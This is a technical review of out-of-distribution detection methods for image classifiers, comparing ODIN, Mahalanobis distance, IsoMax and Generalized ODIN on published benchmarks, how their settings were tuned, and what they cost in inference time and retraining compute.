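This score is the negative squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class average. Mahalanobis distance measures deviations relative to the usual spread of the features. A deviation of 2 units in a direction with a standard deviation of 2 counts the same as a deviation of 1 unit in a direction with a standard deviation of 1.

The detector then changes each pixel value by ε along the sign of the gradient of M, which brings the features closer to the nearest class average. The full version repeats this for several layers of the network, altering the input separately for each layer, and combines the scores with learned weights.

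Lee and colleagues tested the parts separately on a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR10, with house numbers (SVHN) as the unfamiliar data:

| Detector | TNR at 95% TPR | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 32.5 | 89.9 |
| ODIN | 86.6 | 96.7 |
| Mahalanobis, last layer, no step | 54.5 | 93.9 |
| Mahalanobis, last layer, with step | 92.3 | 98.3 |
| Mahalanobis, several layers, no step | 91.5 | 98.4 |
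| Mahalanobis, several layers, with step | 96.4 | 99.1 |

Input preprocessing adds 38 points of TNR when the detector uses only the last layer, but 5 points when it uses several layers. The earlier layers therefore provide much of the same gain here. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) reports a further improvement from combining the Mahalanobis score with ODIN.

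### The tuning problem

These figures come from detectors whose developers chose the settings using images of house numbers. Liang and colleagues tuned ODIN in a similar way. They set aside 1,000 images from each unfamiliar dataset, used them to pick the best of 210 combinations of temperature and step size, and tested on the remaining images. ODIN was therefore already adjusted to the kind of input it would face, and a developer without such images should expect worse results.

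Lee and colleagues therefore also tuned both detectors on adversarial examples, which can be made from in-distribution images. The table compares the TNR at 95% TPR on house-number images under each kind of tuning.

| Network and training data | Maximum probability | ODIN, tuned on OOD data | ODIN, tuned on adversarial examples | Mahalanobis, tuned on OOD data | Mahalanobis, tuned on adversarial examples |
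|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR10 | 40.2 | 86.2 | 70.5 | 90.8 | 89.6 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR100 | 26.7 | 70.6 | 39.8 | 82.5 | 62.2 |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR10 | 32.5 | 86.6 | 40.3 | 96.4 | 75.8 |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR100 | 20.3 | 62.7 | 12.2 | 91.9 | 41.9 |

On the ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR100, tuning without any unfamiliar dataset lowers each detector's score by about 50 points and puts ODIN below the baseline. Liang and colleagues had reported only that it didn't seem to matter which unfamiliar dataset they used for tuning.

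Adversarial examples are an imperfect substitute, though, and tuning ODIN on them may understate what it can do. For the DenseNet trained on SVHN, ODIN tuned this way had exactly the same TNR as the baseline on all three unfamiliar datasets, which suggests that the tuning chose a temperature of 1 and no step. The results could also be too high because, as Macêdo and colleagues point out, the images used to set the strength of the attacks also appeared in the final tests.

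### Choosing the step from familiar data

Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized ODIN*, removed the need for unfamiliar data. They fixed T at 1,000 for ordinary ODIN and chose the step size that gives familiar validation images the highest total score:

$$\varepsilon^* = \arg\max_{\varepsilon} \sum_{x \in \text{validation}} S(\tilde x)$$

They tried only six step sizes, from 0.0025 to 0.08, and used the best one for every unfamiliar dataset. They reasoned that a step that raises familiar scores a lot should also separate them from unfamiliar ones. Their rule doesn't measure how much unfamiliar scores rise, so it relies on the same observation about gradients as ODIN.

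With this rule, ordinary ODIN improved much less on CIFAR10. The DenseNet's TNR was higher than the baseline's on five of six unfamiliar image datasets, but its AUROC was lower on five. On resized TinyImageNet images the TNR was 51.9%, compared with 92.4% when Lee and colleagues tuned on such images. On CIFAR100, however, the rule gave a higher TNR than their tuned version for both TinyImageNet and LSUN. The two groups trained their networks separately, so not all of the difference comes from tuning.

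Generalized ODIN also changes the classifier. It computes each logit as h_j(x)/g(x), where h_j measures how well the features match class j. The divisor g, a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes for each input, acts as a temperature. For detection, Hsu and colleagues drop g and use the largest h_j, much as IsoMax drops the entropic scale after training. With cosine similarity for h, the DenseNet trained on CIFAR100 rejected 77.0% of house numbers, compared with 35.3% for ODIN and 43.3% for Mahalanobis under the same rule for choosing the step.

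The new classifier can be less accurate. For a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR100, accuracy fell from 78.5% to 75.8%. Macêdo and Ludermir criticize this loss and add that heavy dropout, the remedy Hsu and colleagues suggest, still leaves a loss of about one percent and makes detection about ten percent worse. They also object that the familiar images used to choose the step size were reused in the test. This reuse probably inflated the results far less than ODIN's original tuning did, because the step size was chosen from only six candidates and without unfamiliar data.

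### Compared with IsoMax and entropy

Macêdo and colleagues compared IsoMax and the entropic score with ODIN and Mahalanobis, using results tuned on adversarial examples. The table gives AUROC in percent, averaged over three unfamiliar datasets.

| Network | Training data | ODIN | Mahalanobis | IsoMax, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | CIFAR10 | 96.1 | 98.4 | 97.8 |
| DenseNet | CIFAR100 | 86.4 | 95.4 | 92.0 |
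| DenseNet | SVHN | 93.5 | 99.4 | 99.1 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR10 | 91.2 | 98.0 | 96.3 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR100 | 79.2 | 84.7 | 90.3 |
| ResNet-34 | SVHN | 91.8 | 98.7 | 98.3 |

ODIN scores lower than IsoMax in all 18 comparisons, by 0.5 to 13.1 points. For the DenseNet trained on CIFAR10 and tested on house numbers, ODIN scores 92.7% and IsoMax 96.7%. Mahalanobis scores higher than IsoMax in 13 comparisons, eight of them by less than two points, and lower in five. Its largest deficit is 11.1 points, for the ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR100 and tested on LSUN. Averaged over all 18 comparisons, Mahalanobis and IsoMax score almost the same.

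ODIN and Mahalanobis ran on ordinarily trained networks, so the comparison is between complete methods and doesn't show whether entropy is a better score than a score that uses preprocessing. The ODIN and Mahalanobis figures are also within 0.3 points of those Lee and colleagues had published for their own networks. Macêdo and colleagues conclude that removing the entropic scale works much better than adjusting the temperature after training. But IsoMax also replaces ordinary logits with distances, so the results don't isolate the effect of the scale.

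The ranking also depends on tuning. When Lee and colleagues tuned Mahalanobis on unfamiliar data, it had a higher AUROC than IsoMax with entropy in all 18 comparisons. For the ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR100 and tested on LSUN, this tuning raised Mahalanobis's AUROC from 82.3% to 98.2%, compared with 93.3% for IsoMax. IsoMax is competitive with Mahalanobis when the developer has no examples of the inputs to reject, but not when the developer has good examples to tune on.

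### ODIN on an IsoMax network

A developer can also combine the two methods, because IsoMax changes the training and ODIN is applied to the trained network. *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2017) had already tested a different training loss with ODIN. Macêdo and colleagues applied ODIN to both ordinary and IsoMax networks, using entropy as the final score because it always beat the maximum probability. The table gives the TNR at 95% TPR, averaged over three unfamiliar datasets.

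| Network | Training data | Ordinary | IsoMax | Ordinary with ODIN | IsoMax with ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | CIFAR10 | 53.3 | 84.1 | 91.9 | 95.3 |
| DenseNet | CIFAR100 | 22.3 | 45.1 | 64.4 | 83.1 |
| DenseNet | SVHN | 90.1 | 95.9 | 95.5 | 96.7 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR10 | 50.8 | 78.6 | 73.7 | 85.6 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR100 | 22.4 | 41.8 | 64.0 | 77.9 |
| ResNet-34 | SVHN | 71.7 | 92.4 | 79.9 | 93.5 |

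Combining ODIN with IsoMax gave the best result in all six cases. ODIN added 38.0 and 36.1 points to the IsoMax networks trained on CIFAR100, but only about one point to the IsoMax networks trained on SVHN, which were already rejecting most unfamiliar images.

These gains are probably overstated, because Macêdo and colleagues tuned ODIN on unfamiliar data. With that tuning, ODIN on an ordinary network also beat plain IsoMax in three of the six cases, but it lost every comparison when tuned on adversarial examples. It is fairer to compare IsoMax with ordinary training when both use ODIN, and IsoMax then leads by 1.2 to 18.7 points. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the step from that of the temperature, so we can't tell how much of the gain would remain without the backward pass.

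### Larger images

Hsu and colleagues also tested the detectors on 224-by-224-pixel images from DomainNet, which shows the same classes in several styles. They trained a ResNet-34 on photographs of 173 classes and chose the step size from familiar data alone. The table gives the AUROC for unfamiliar classes in four styles.

| Unfamiliar images | Maximum probability | ODIN | Mahalanobis | Generalized ODIN |
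|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 75.1 | 69.9 | 53.6 | 69.8 |
| Sketches | 81.8 | 85.7 | 60.4 | 89.1 |
| Infographics | 82.1 | 85.3 | 80.9 | 90.9 |
| Quick drawings | 80.5 | 96.9 | 66.1 | 97.4 |

ODIN and its generalized version did better than the maximum probability when both the classes and the style were new, but about five points worse when only the classes were new. Mahalanobis was close to chance on photographs of new classes, which are near-OOD data. This may be partly because Hsu and colleagues weighted every layer equally, since learning the weights would have required OOD data.

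Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier describe a similar problem with Mahalanobis distance, which an earlier study found unstable on ImageNet. Later work fixed much of the instability by normalizing the features, so the distance itself was probably not the cause.

The kind of image seems to matter as well as its size. *SABRE* (Wisell and Sekeh, 2026) compared nine post-hoc detectors on image encoders such as CLIP, without retraining the encoders. With 100 ImageNet classes as the familiar data, Mahalanobis had an AUROC of 93.1% to 96.6% on four unfamiliar datasets, a few points below the energy score's 98.5% to 99.2%. On microscope images of colorectal tissue, with some tissue types treated as unfamiliar, Mahalanobis reached 79.6%, while energy fell to 43.6% and the maximum probability to 29.9%, both worse than chance. Each test used only 250 familiar and 250 unfamiliar images, but the same pattern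 appeared on all five encoders.

Wisell and Sekeh used Mahalanobis distance as a density score on the encoder's output, so their results are evidence about the distance rather than preprocessing. They cite ODIN but don't test it. The DomainNet results therefore remain more informative about ODIN on large images, although they are six years old and come from a single ResNet-34 design.

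## Why entropy adds little inference cost, in operations and in milliseconds

Entropy takes a little arithmetic on the logits, which the classifier has already computed to choose a label. Input preprocessing takes a backward pass and a second forward pass through the whole network, so it adds millions of times as many operations as entropy does. The difference in measured running time is smaller and less consistent, because software overhead also takes time.

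### Counting operations

The usual formula for entropy, −Σ p log p, takes a division and a logarithm for every class. The earlier formula, which subtracts the average logit from the energy, is cheaper to compute:

$$H = \log S - \frac{1}{S}\sum_j e^{z_j} z_j, \qquad S = \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

For each class, the program computes one exponential, multiplies it by the logit and updates two running totals. It then needs one logarithm, one division and one subtraction, however many classes there are. That makes about 40 operations for ten classes and 4,000 for a thousand. A system that already reports probabilities has the exponentials and S, so entropy adds only one product and one addition per class. (Programs usually subtract the largest logit from all the others beforehand to keep the exponentials small, which costs two more simple operations per class.)

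The forward pass takes far more operations than computing the entropy. A typical layer of a ResNet-34 for CIFAR applies 64 filters, each covering 3 by 3 positions in 64 channels, at 1,024 places in the picture. That takes 3 × 3 × 64 × 64 × 1,024, or 37.7 million, multiply-adds (a multiplication followed by an addition). The network has 29 layers that each need this many, because it halves the height and width whenever it doubles the number of channels. The remaining layers bring the total to 1.16 billion. The same calculation for ImageNet pictures gives 3.66 billion.

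| Classes | Picture size | Multiply-adds in one forward pass | Operations for entropy | Entropy as a share of the forward pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32 by 32 | 1.16 billion | 40 | 1 in 29 million |
| 100 | 32 by 32 | 1.16 billion | 400 | 1 in 2.9 million |
| 1,000 | 224 by 224 | 3.66 billion | 4,000 | 1 in 0.9 million |

An exponential takes longer than an addition, but even if each exponential counted as 100 operations, entropy for a thousand classes would add only 0.003% to the forward pass. IsoMax's distance layer also barely changes the total amount of computation. With 512 features and ten classes, it replaces 5,120 multiply-adds with about as many subtractions and squarings, plus ten square roots.

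A full backward pass calculates how each layer's input and weights affect the result. Each of these two calculations takes about as much work as the layer's forward pass. Preprocessing needs only the effect of the input, but libraries such as PyTorch calculate both unless the developer turns the weight gradients off. The backward pass therefore takes about as much work as one or two forward passes, and preprocessing as a whole adds the equivalent of two or three.

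### The timing experiment

Macêdo and colleagues timed the two scores and preprocessing on an Intel i7-4790K desktop processor and an Nvidia GTX 1080 Ti graphics card. They processed one image at a time and averaged the delay over the whole dataset. The table gives the average delays in milliseconds. The ResNet has 34 layers, and "max" means the maximum probability score.

| Network and training data | Hardware | Ordinary, max | Ordinary, entropy | IsoMax, max | IsoMax, entropy | Preprocessing |
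|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR10 | CPU | 18.1 | 19.4 | 18.0 | 19.2 | 242.4 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR10 | GPU | 11.6 | 13.0 | 11.6 | 11.5 | 39.2 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR100 | CPU | 18.4 | 19.8 | 18.4 | 19.3 | 261.0 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR100 | GPU | 12.9 | 11.4 | 11.8 | 11.5 | 39.6 |
| DenseNet, SVHN | CPU | 18.1 | 18.6 | 18.3 | 18.6 | 241.5 |
| DenseNet, SVHN | GPU | 11.6 | 11.9 | 11.7 | 11.6 | 39.6 |
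| ResNet, CIFAR10 | CPU | 22.3 | 23.2 | 23.0 | 23.5 | 250.4 |
| ResNet, CIFAR10 | GPU | 4.5 | 3.8 | 4.2 | 4.1 | 15.4 |
| ResNet, CIFAR100 | CPU | 23.3 | 23.1 | 23.3 | 23.8 | 252.6 |
| ResNet, CIFAR100 | GPU | 4.3 | 3.9 | 4.3 | 4.2 | 14.8 |
| ResNet, SVHN | CPU | 23.1 | 23.4 | 23.4 | 23.3 | 263.8 |
| ResNet, SVHN | GPU | 4.2 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 15.7 |

The times in the two score columns include classifying the picture, while the last column covers only preprocessing. The conference and journal papers print identical figures, so they report a single experiment.

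Entropy was slower than the maximum probability in 12 of the 24 comparisons, faster in 11 and equal in one. It can't actually be faster to compute, since it takes the same exponentials plus extra arithmetic. On the GPU, entropy was 1.4 ms slower for the ordinary DenseNet trained on CIFAR10 and 1.5 ms faster for the one trained on CIFAR100. Macêdo and colleagues report standard deviations below 0.3, so the delays must have drifted between runs by more than that figure suggests.

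On the CPU, entropy was slower in 10 of 12 comparisons, by 0.6 ms on average, or 3% of the total delay. The slowdown might be real, but the arithmetic can't explain it. At 4 GHz, 0.6 ms is about 2.5 million clock cycles, while the calculation takes 40 operations for ten classes. The gap was also about the same for ten classes as for a hundred. Software overhead or drift is a more likely explanation.

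The GPU times suggest how large such overhead can be. The DenseNet needs about 0.29 billion multiply-adds, counted the same way, which is a quarter of the ResNet's total, but it took nearly three times as long. It has 100 layers instead of 34, and both networks took about 0.12 ms per layer. When the GPU processes one small image at a time, it probably spends most of its time starting each layer's calculation. Entropy adds a few more short calculations of this kind, so the time it adds depends more on how the software runs them than on how many operations they contain.

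### Three, four or ten times slower

Published estimates of inference time with preprocessing range from three to ten times the normal time. Macêdo and colleagues derive the lowest estimate by counting passes. ODIN needs two forward passes and a backward pass, which usually takes longer than a forward pass, so they conclude that it makes inference at least three times slower. If the backward pass includes weight gradients, the same method gives a factor of four.

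On the GPU, the preprocessing phase alone took 3.1 to 3.7 times as long as classifying with an ordinary network and the maximum probability score. Those ratios cover the whole procedure if the phase includes both forward passes, but the total rises to 4.1 to 4.7 times if it leaves one out. The published figure of "about four" fits either reading.

Macêdo and Ludermir later restated this as "at least four times", which is a stronger claim than one experiment on one graphics card can support. Macêdo's DisMax paper lists Generalized ODIN with preprocessing at 26% of normal speed for CIFAR10 and 24% for CIFAR100, or about four times the delay.

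On the CPU, preprocessing took 10.8 to 14.2 times as long as classification, so "about ten times" is rounded down. If preprocessing includes one forward pass of 18 ms, the DenseNet's backward pass took about 224 ms, which is as long as twelve forward passes, not the one or two expected from operation counts. Macêdo and colleagues don't investigate the cause. The library's forward pass may have been much better optimized for this processor than its backward pass, or storing the layers' outputs for the backward pass may have slowed preprocessing. A factor of three or four should therefore carry over better to other machines than the factor of ten, which is specific to that processor and software.

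They didn't measure energy either. They assume that energy use and computational cost rise in proportion to delay, which requires the hardware to draw constant power. A GPU draws less power while waiting for small layers to start than when it is busy, so the energy ratio could be higher or lower than the delay ratio.

Researchers also disagree about how much this matters. Macêdo and colleagues call the extra computation a severe economic and environmental limitation. *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence* (2025), which compares detectors on a ResNet-101, describes ODIN's backward pass as a modest increase in computation per image. Both descriptions can be reasonable, since quadrupling the delay matters little to a hospital that checks a few hundred scans a day but a great deal to a service that labels millions of photographs.

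### What retraining costs

IsoMax avoids preprocessing, but the network has to be trained with IsoMax. Macêdo and colleagues trained for 300 epochs, or passes through the training data, which comes to 15 million images with the 50,000 CIFAR training images. Each image takes a forward pass and a full backward pass, which together require about as much computation as three forward passes, so training requires the equivalent of about 45 million forward passes.

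Preprocessing adds about three forward passes of compute per query, about the same as processing one image in training. If a developer retrains a working network only to avoid preprocessing, the compute saved therefore matches the compute spent on retraining once the number of queries equals the number of images processed across all epochs. That is about 15 million queries for CIFAR and about 115 million for ImageNet, which has 1.28 million images and is trained for 90 epochs. If the developer turns off the weight gradients during preprocessing, it adds only two forward passes, and the CIFAR figure rises to 22.5 million.

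A camera that sends 30 pictures a second reaches 15 million in under six days, while a clinic that sends 1,000 a day would take 41 years.

Retraining can take fewer queries to save time than to save operations. Macêdo and colleagues trained on 64 images at once, which uses a GPU much more efficiently than processing single images. Preprocessing 15 million images one by one, at 39.2 ms each, takes 6.8 days on their GPU. If training took one day, it would save that much time after 2.2 million queries.

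Checking the entropic scale takes more compute than the calculation above allows for. Trying three scales with three random seeds each takes nine training runs, which moves the break-even point from 15 million queries to 135 million. ODIN also needs tuning, but this takes much less compute because the network isn't retrained. Testing all 210 combinations of temperature and step size on 2,000 images, at four forward passes each, takes about 1.7 million forward passes, or 4% of the compute for one training run.

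None of this applies when the developer has to train a network anyway, because training needs some loss and IsoMax uses the same network and number of epochs as ordinary training. The scale adds one multiplication per class and the distances take about as much computation as the usual last layer, so IsoMax adds practically no computation to training.

Macêdo and Ludermir argue that this is normal, because real applications usually have their own data and need at least some fine-tuning. They also point out that a network trained once may run thousands or millions of times. Their argument is weaker for someone who uses a ready-made network and has no access to its training data. That person can still get the entropy with little extra computation, but on an ordinary network it detects out-of-distribution inputs only slightly better than the maximum probability does.

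### What other scores cost

The maximum probability, energy and entropy all use one exponential per class. The minimum distance score takes less computation because an IsoMax+ network already finds the nearest prototype when it chooses the label. Likewise, the largest logit adds no computation because a classifier already finds it when choosing the label. These differences are far too small to justify choosing one score over another.

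*TriScore* timed 16 detectors on a CIFAR10 benchmark with an Nvidia H100, a data-center GPU. It didn't time plain entropy. The table shows six of the results.

| Score | Work after the first forward pass | Total time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest logit | Practically none | 19.2 |
| Maximum probability | One exponential per class | 25.6 |
| Energy | One exponential per class and a logarithm | 26.9 |
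| ODIN | A backward pass and a second forward pass | 39.1 |
| GEN | Sorting the probabilities and raising them to a power | 84.8 |
| Nearest neighbors | A search through stored training features | 380.4 |

ODIN took only 1.5 times as long as the maximum probability, although it needs about four times the computation. The totals probably include tasks that every method shares, such as loading images. If ODIN's computation equals four forward passes, one pass over the benchmark takes about 4.5 seconds and the shared tasks take about 21 seconds. This estimate is rough, because the running times for the largest logit and the maximum probability differ by more than six seconds, although the two scores need almost the same arithmetic.

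GEN took more than twice as long as ODIN, even though GEN needs no backward pass. *TriScore* attributes this to the way the code processes each batch after the forward pass. A formula that needs few operations can therefore still run slowly, which is a good reason to time one's own entropy code.

Distance scores add little inference time if they don't use preprocessing. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) timed three detectors on an Nvidia A100, one image at a time, including the image encoder. On CIFAR10, the maximum probability took 5.88 ms, nearest neighbors 6.01 ms and Mahalanobis distance 6.12 ms. On STL-10, another small photograph collection, the times were 5.84, 6.15 and 6.19 ms. Mahalanobis distance therefore took 4% to 6% longer than the maximum probability. *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence* also describes its overhead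 per query as negligible. The full detector from 2018 was slow almost entirely because of its preprocessing.

The time a nearest-neighbor search takes depends on how many training pictures the detector stores and how efficiently the software searches them. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, comparing 2,048 features with 1.28 million stored pictures takes 2.6 billion multiply-adds, nearly two thirds of the roughly 4.1 billion in a forward pass. For CIFAR10, with 50,000 stored pictures and 512 features, the search should take only 26 million, or about 2% of a ResNet-34 forward pass, but *TriScore* measured a total time nearly 15 times that of the maximum probability. The search also needs between 3.9 and 15.5 gigabytes of memory for ImageNet, depending on the network, while entropy stores only its threshold.

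Methods that run several networks require the most computation. Macêdo lists a deep ensemble, which averages the predictions of separately trained networks, at 10.3% of normal speed for CIFAR10 and 12.3% for CIFAR100, roughly as expected from ten networks run one after another. Running them in parallel on ten machines would shorten the delay but not reduce the total computation. Monte Carlo dropout with 30 runs, as in the ImageNet comparison of Galil and colleagues, needs about 30 forward passes.

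Two single-network methods in Macêdo's comparison slow inference less. SNGP ran at 62.5% of normal speed for CIFAR10 and 74.9% for CIFAR100. DUQ, which compares features with one center per class, ran at 45.0% and 79.9%. DUQ should be slower on CIFAR100 because it has more classes, so these percentages are only approximate.

### Cheaper gradients

A detector that uses gradients can stop the backward pass before it reaches the pixels. *Gradient Short-Circuit* (2025) proposes using gradients to find and change the features that most support a prediction. In tests on a DenseNet trained on CIFAR100, run one image at a time, the exact version took three to four times as much computation as computing the maximum probability. An approximate version estimates the result of the second forward pass and needs only a partial backward pass, which cuts operations and time by nearly half.

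*TriScore*'s own detector also stops its backward passes at a late layer. It runs three forward and three backward passes and took 65.4 seconds on the benchmark above. ODIN can't stop early because it changes the pixels, so its gradient has to go through every layer.

### Batches and small devices

Processing many pictures at once spreads the time needed to start each layer over the whole batch. This reduces the time per picture for every method, including ODIN, without changing the number of operations per picture. The ratio between the methods' times should then be closer to the ratio between their operation counts.

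Timing a batch of pictures measures throughput, which matters to a company sorting stored photographs. A robot has to wait for each picture's result, so the time for a single picture matters more. *COMBOOD* (2026), which combines distance-based signals into one detector, notes that research has largely neglected inference time. Its own timings are averages per picture over a test set, so they are a better measure of throughput than of the wait for a single result.

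Detection can even save time when a slow step follows. *AP-OOD* (2026) detects unfamiliar texts using PEGASUS, a language model whose encoder reads a text and whose decoder writes a summary. The encoder takes about 10% of the model's running time, and the detector takes less than 20% of the combined encoder and detector time, so it adds at most about 2.5% to the total. Rejecting a text before decoding saves the other 90%, so rejecting about 3% of texts is enough to make up for the added time. Entropy is computed from the classifier's output, so it can't save any of the classifier's own work, but it can save a later step, such as a review by a larger model.

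All these timings come from desktop or data-center hardware, so the cost on phones and embedded chips has to be estimated. Memory is likely to be a bigger obstacle there than on a desktop. During a forward pass, a device can discard each layer's output once later layers have used it, but a backward pass needs most of these outputs again. For a ResNet-34 and one CIFAR picture, the convolution outputs alone come to about a million numbers, or 4 megabytes at standard precision, while a forward pass can run in less than 1 megabyte. Some software for small devices also supports only forward passes. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes its detector as suited to on-device use partly because it needs only forward passes, which is also true of entropy.

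### Choosing detectors under a budget

When several detectors are available, a system can limit how many it runs on each picture. Wisell and Sekeh built a system in which language models choose among nine detectors, with at most three calls per picture. It weights each detector by its AUROC A on a small labeled sample from the place where the system will be used:

$$w = \max(0,\; 2A - 1)$$

A detector with an AUROC of 0.8 gets a weight of 0.6, and one at or below 0.5 gets a weight of zero. This matters for images of colorectal tissue, where several detectors do worse than chance. The table shows the results on these images for one CLIP encoder.

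| Method | Average detector calls per picture | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All nine detectors, equal weights | 9.0 | 68.6 |
| All nine detectors, weighted | 9.0 | 78.7 |
| Random choice, same weights | 2.3 | 76.6 |
| Choice by language models | 2.6 | 76.3 |
| Best single detector | 1.0 | 79.9 |

The language models reached 97% of the weighted pool's AUROC with fewer than a third of the calls, but random selection did just as well. Wisell and Sekeh therefore credit the weights rather than the order of selection. The weights also needed little data, since the AUROC was 78.1% with 50 labeled examples and 75.7% with 250.

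The best single detector beat every combination, and a developer could look for it by ranking the detectors on the same labeled sample used to set the weights. Wisell and Sekeh object that nobody can know in advance which detector will be best. With a small sample, the top-ranked detector might not be the true best, but it would probably be a good one.

Their budget counts detector calls but not the computation used to choose the detectors. The language model that chooses them has 8 billion parameters, so it needs roughly 8 billion multiply-adds for each token it writes, about as many as seven forward passes of a ResNet-34 on a CIFAR image. When the scores are as simple as entropy and energy, computing all of them takes far fewer operations than asking a language model which one to use.

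A score that takes little compute can also be used to decide when to run a slower method. Lindner, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) do this in *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring*. Their method searches through rotated, resized or sheared versions of a picture and keeps the one with the most familiar OOD score. It runs this search only if the original picture scores as unfamiliar enough. They added this gate to protect accuracy on ordinary pictures, but it also avoids unnecessary searches. A developer could use entropy in the same way and run ODIN only on borderline pictures. If a tenth of pictures are borderline, the average computation falls from 4 forward passes per picture to 1.3. However, an unfamiliar picture with very low entropy would never reach ODIN, so the gate doesn't help where entropy fails and a better detector is most needed.
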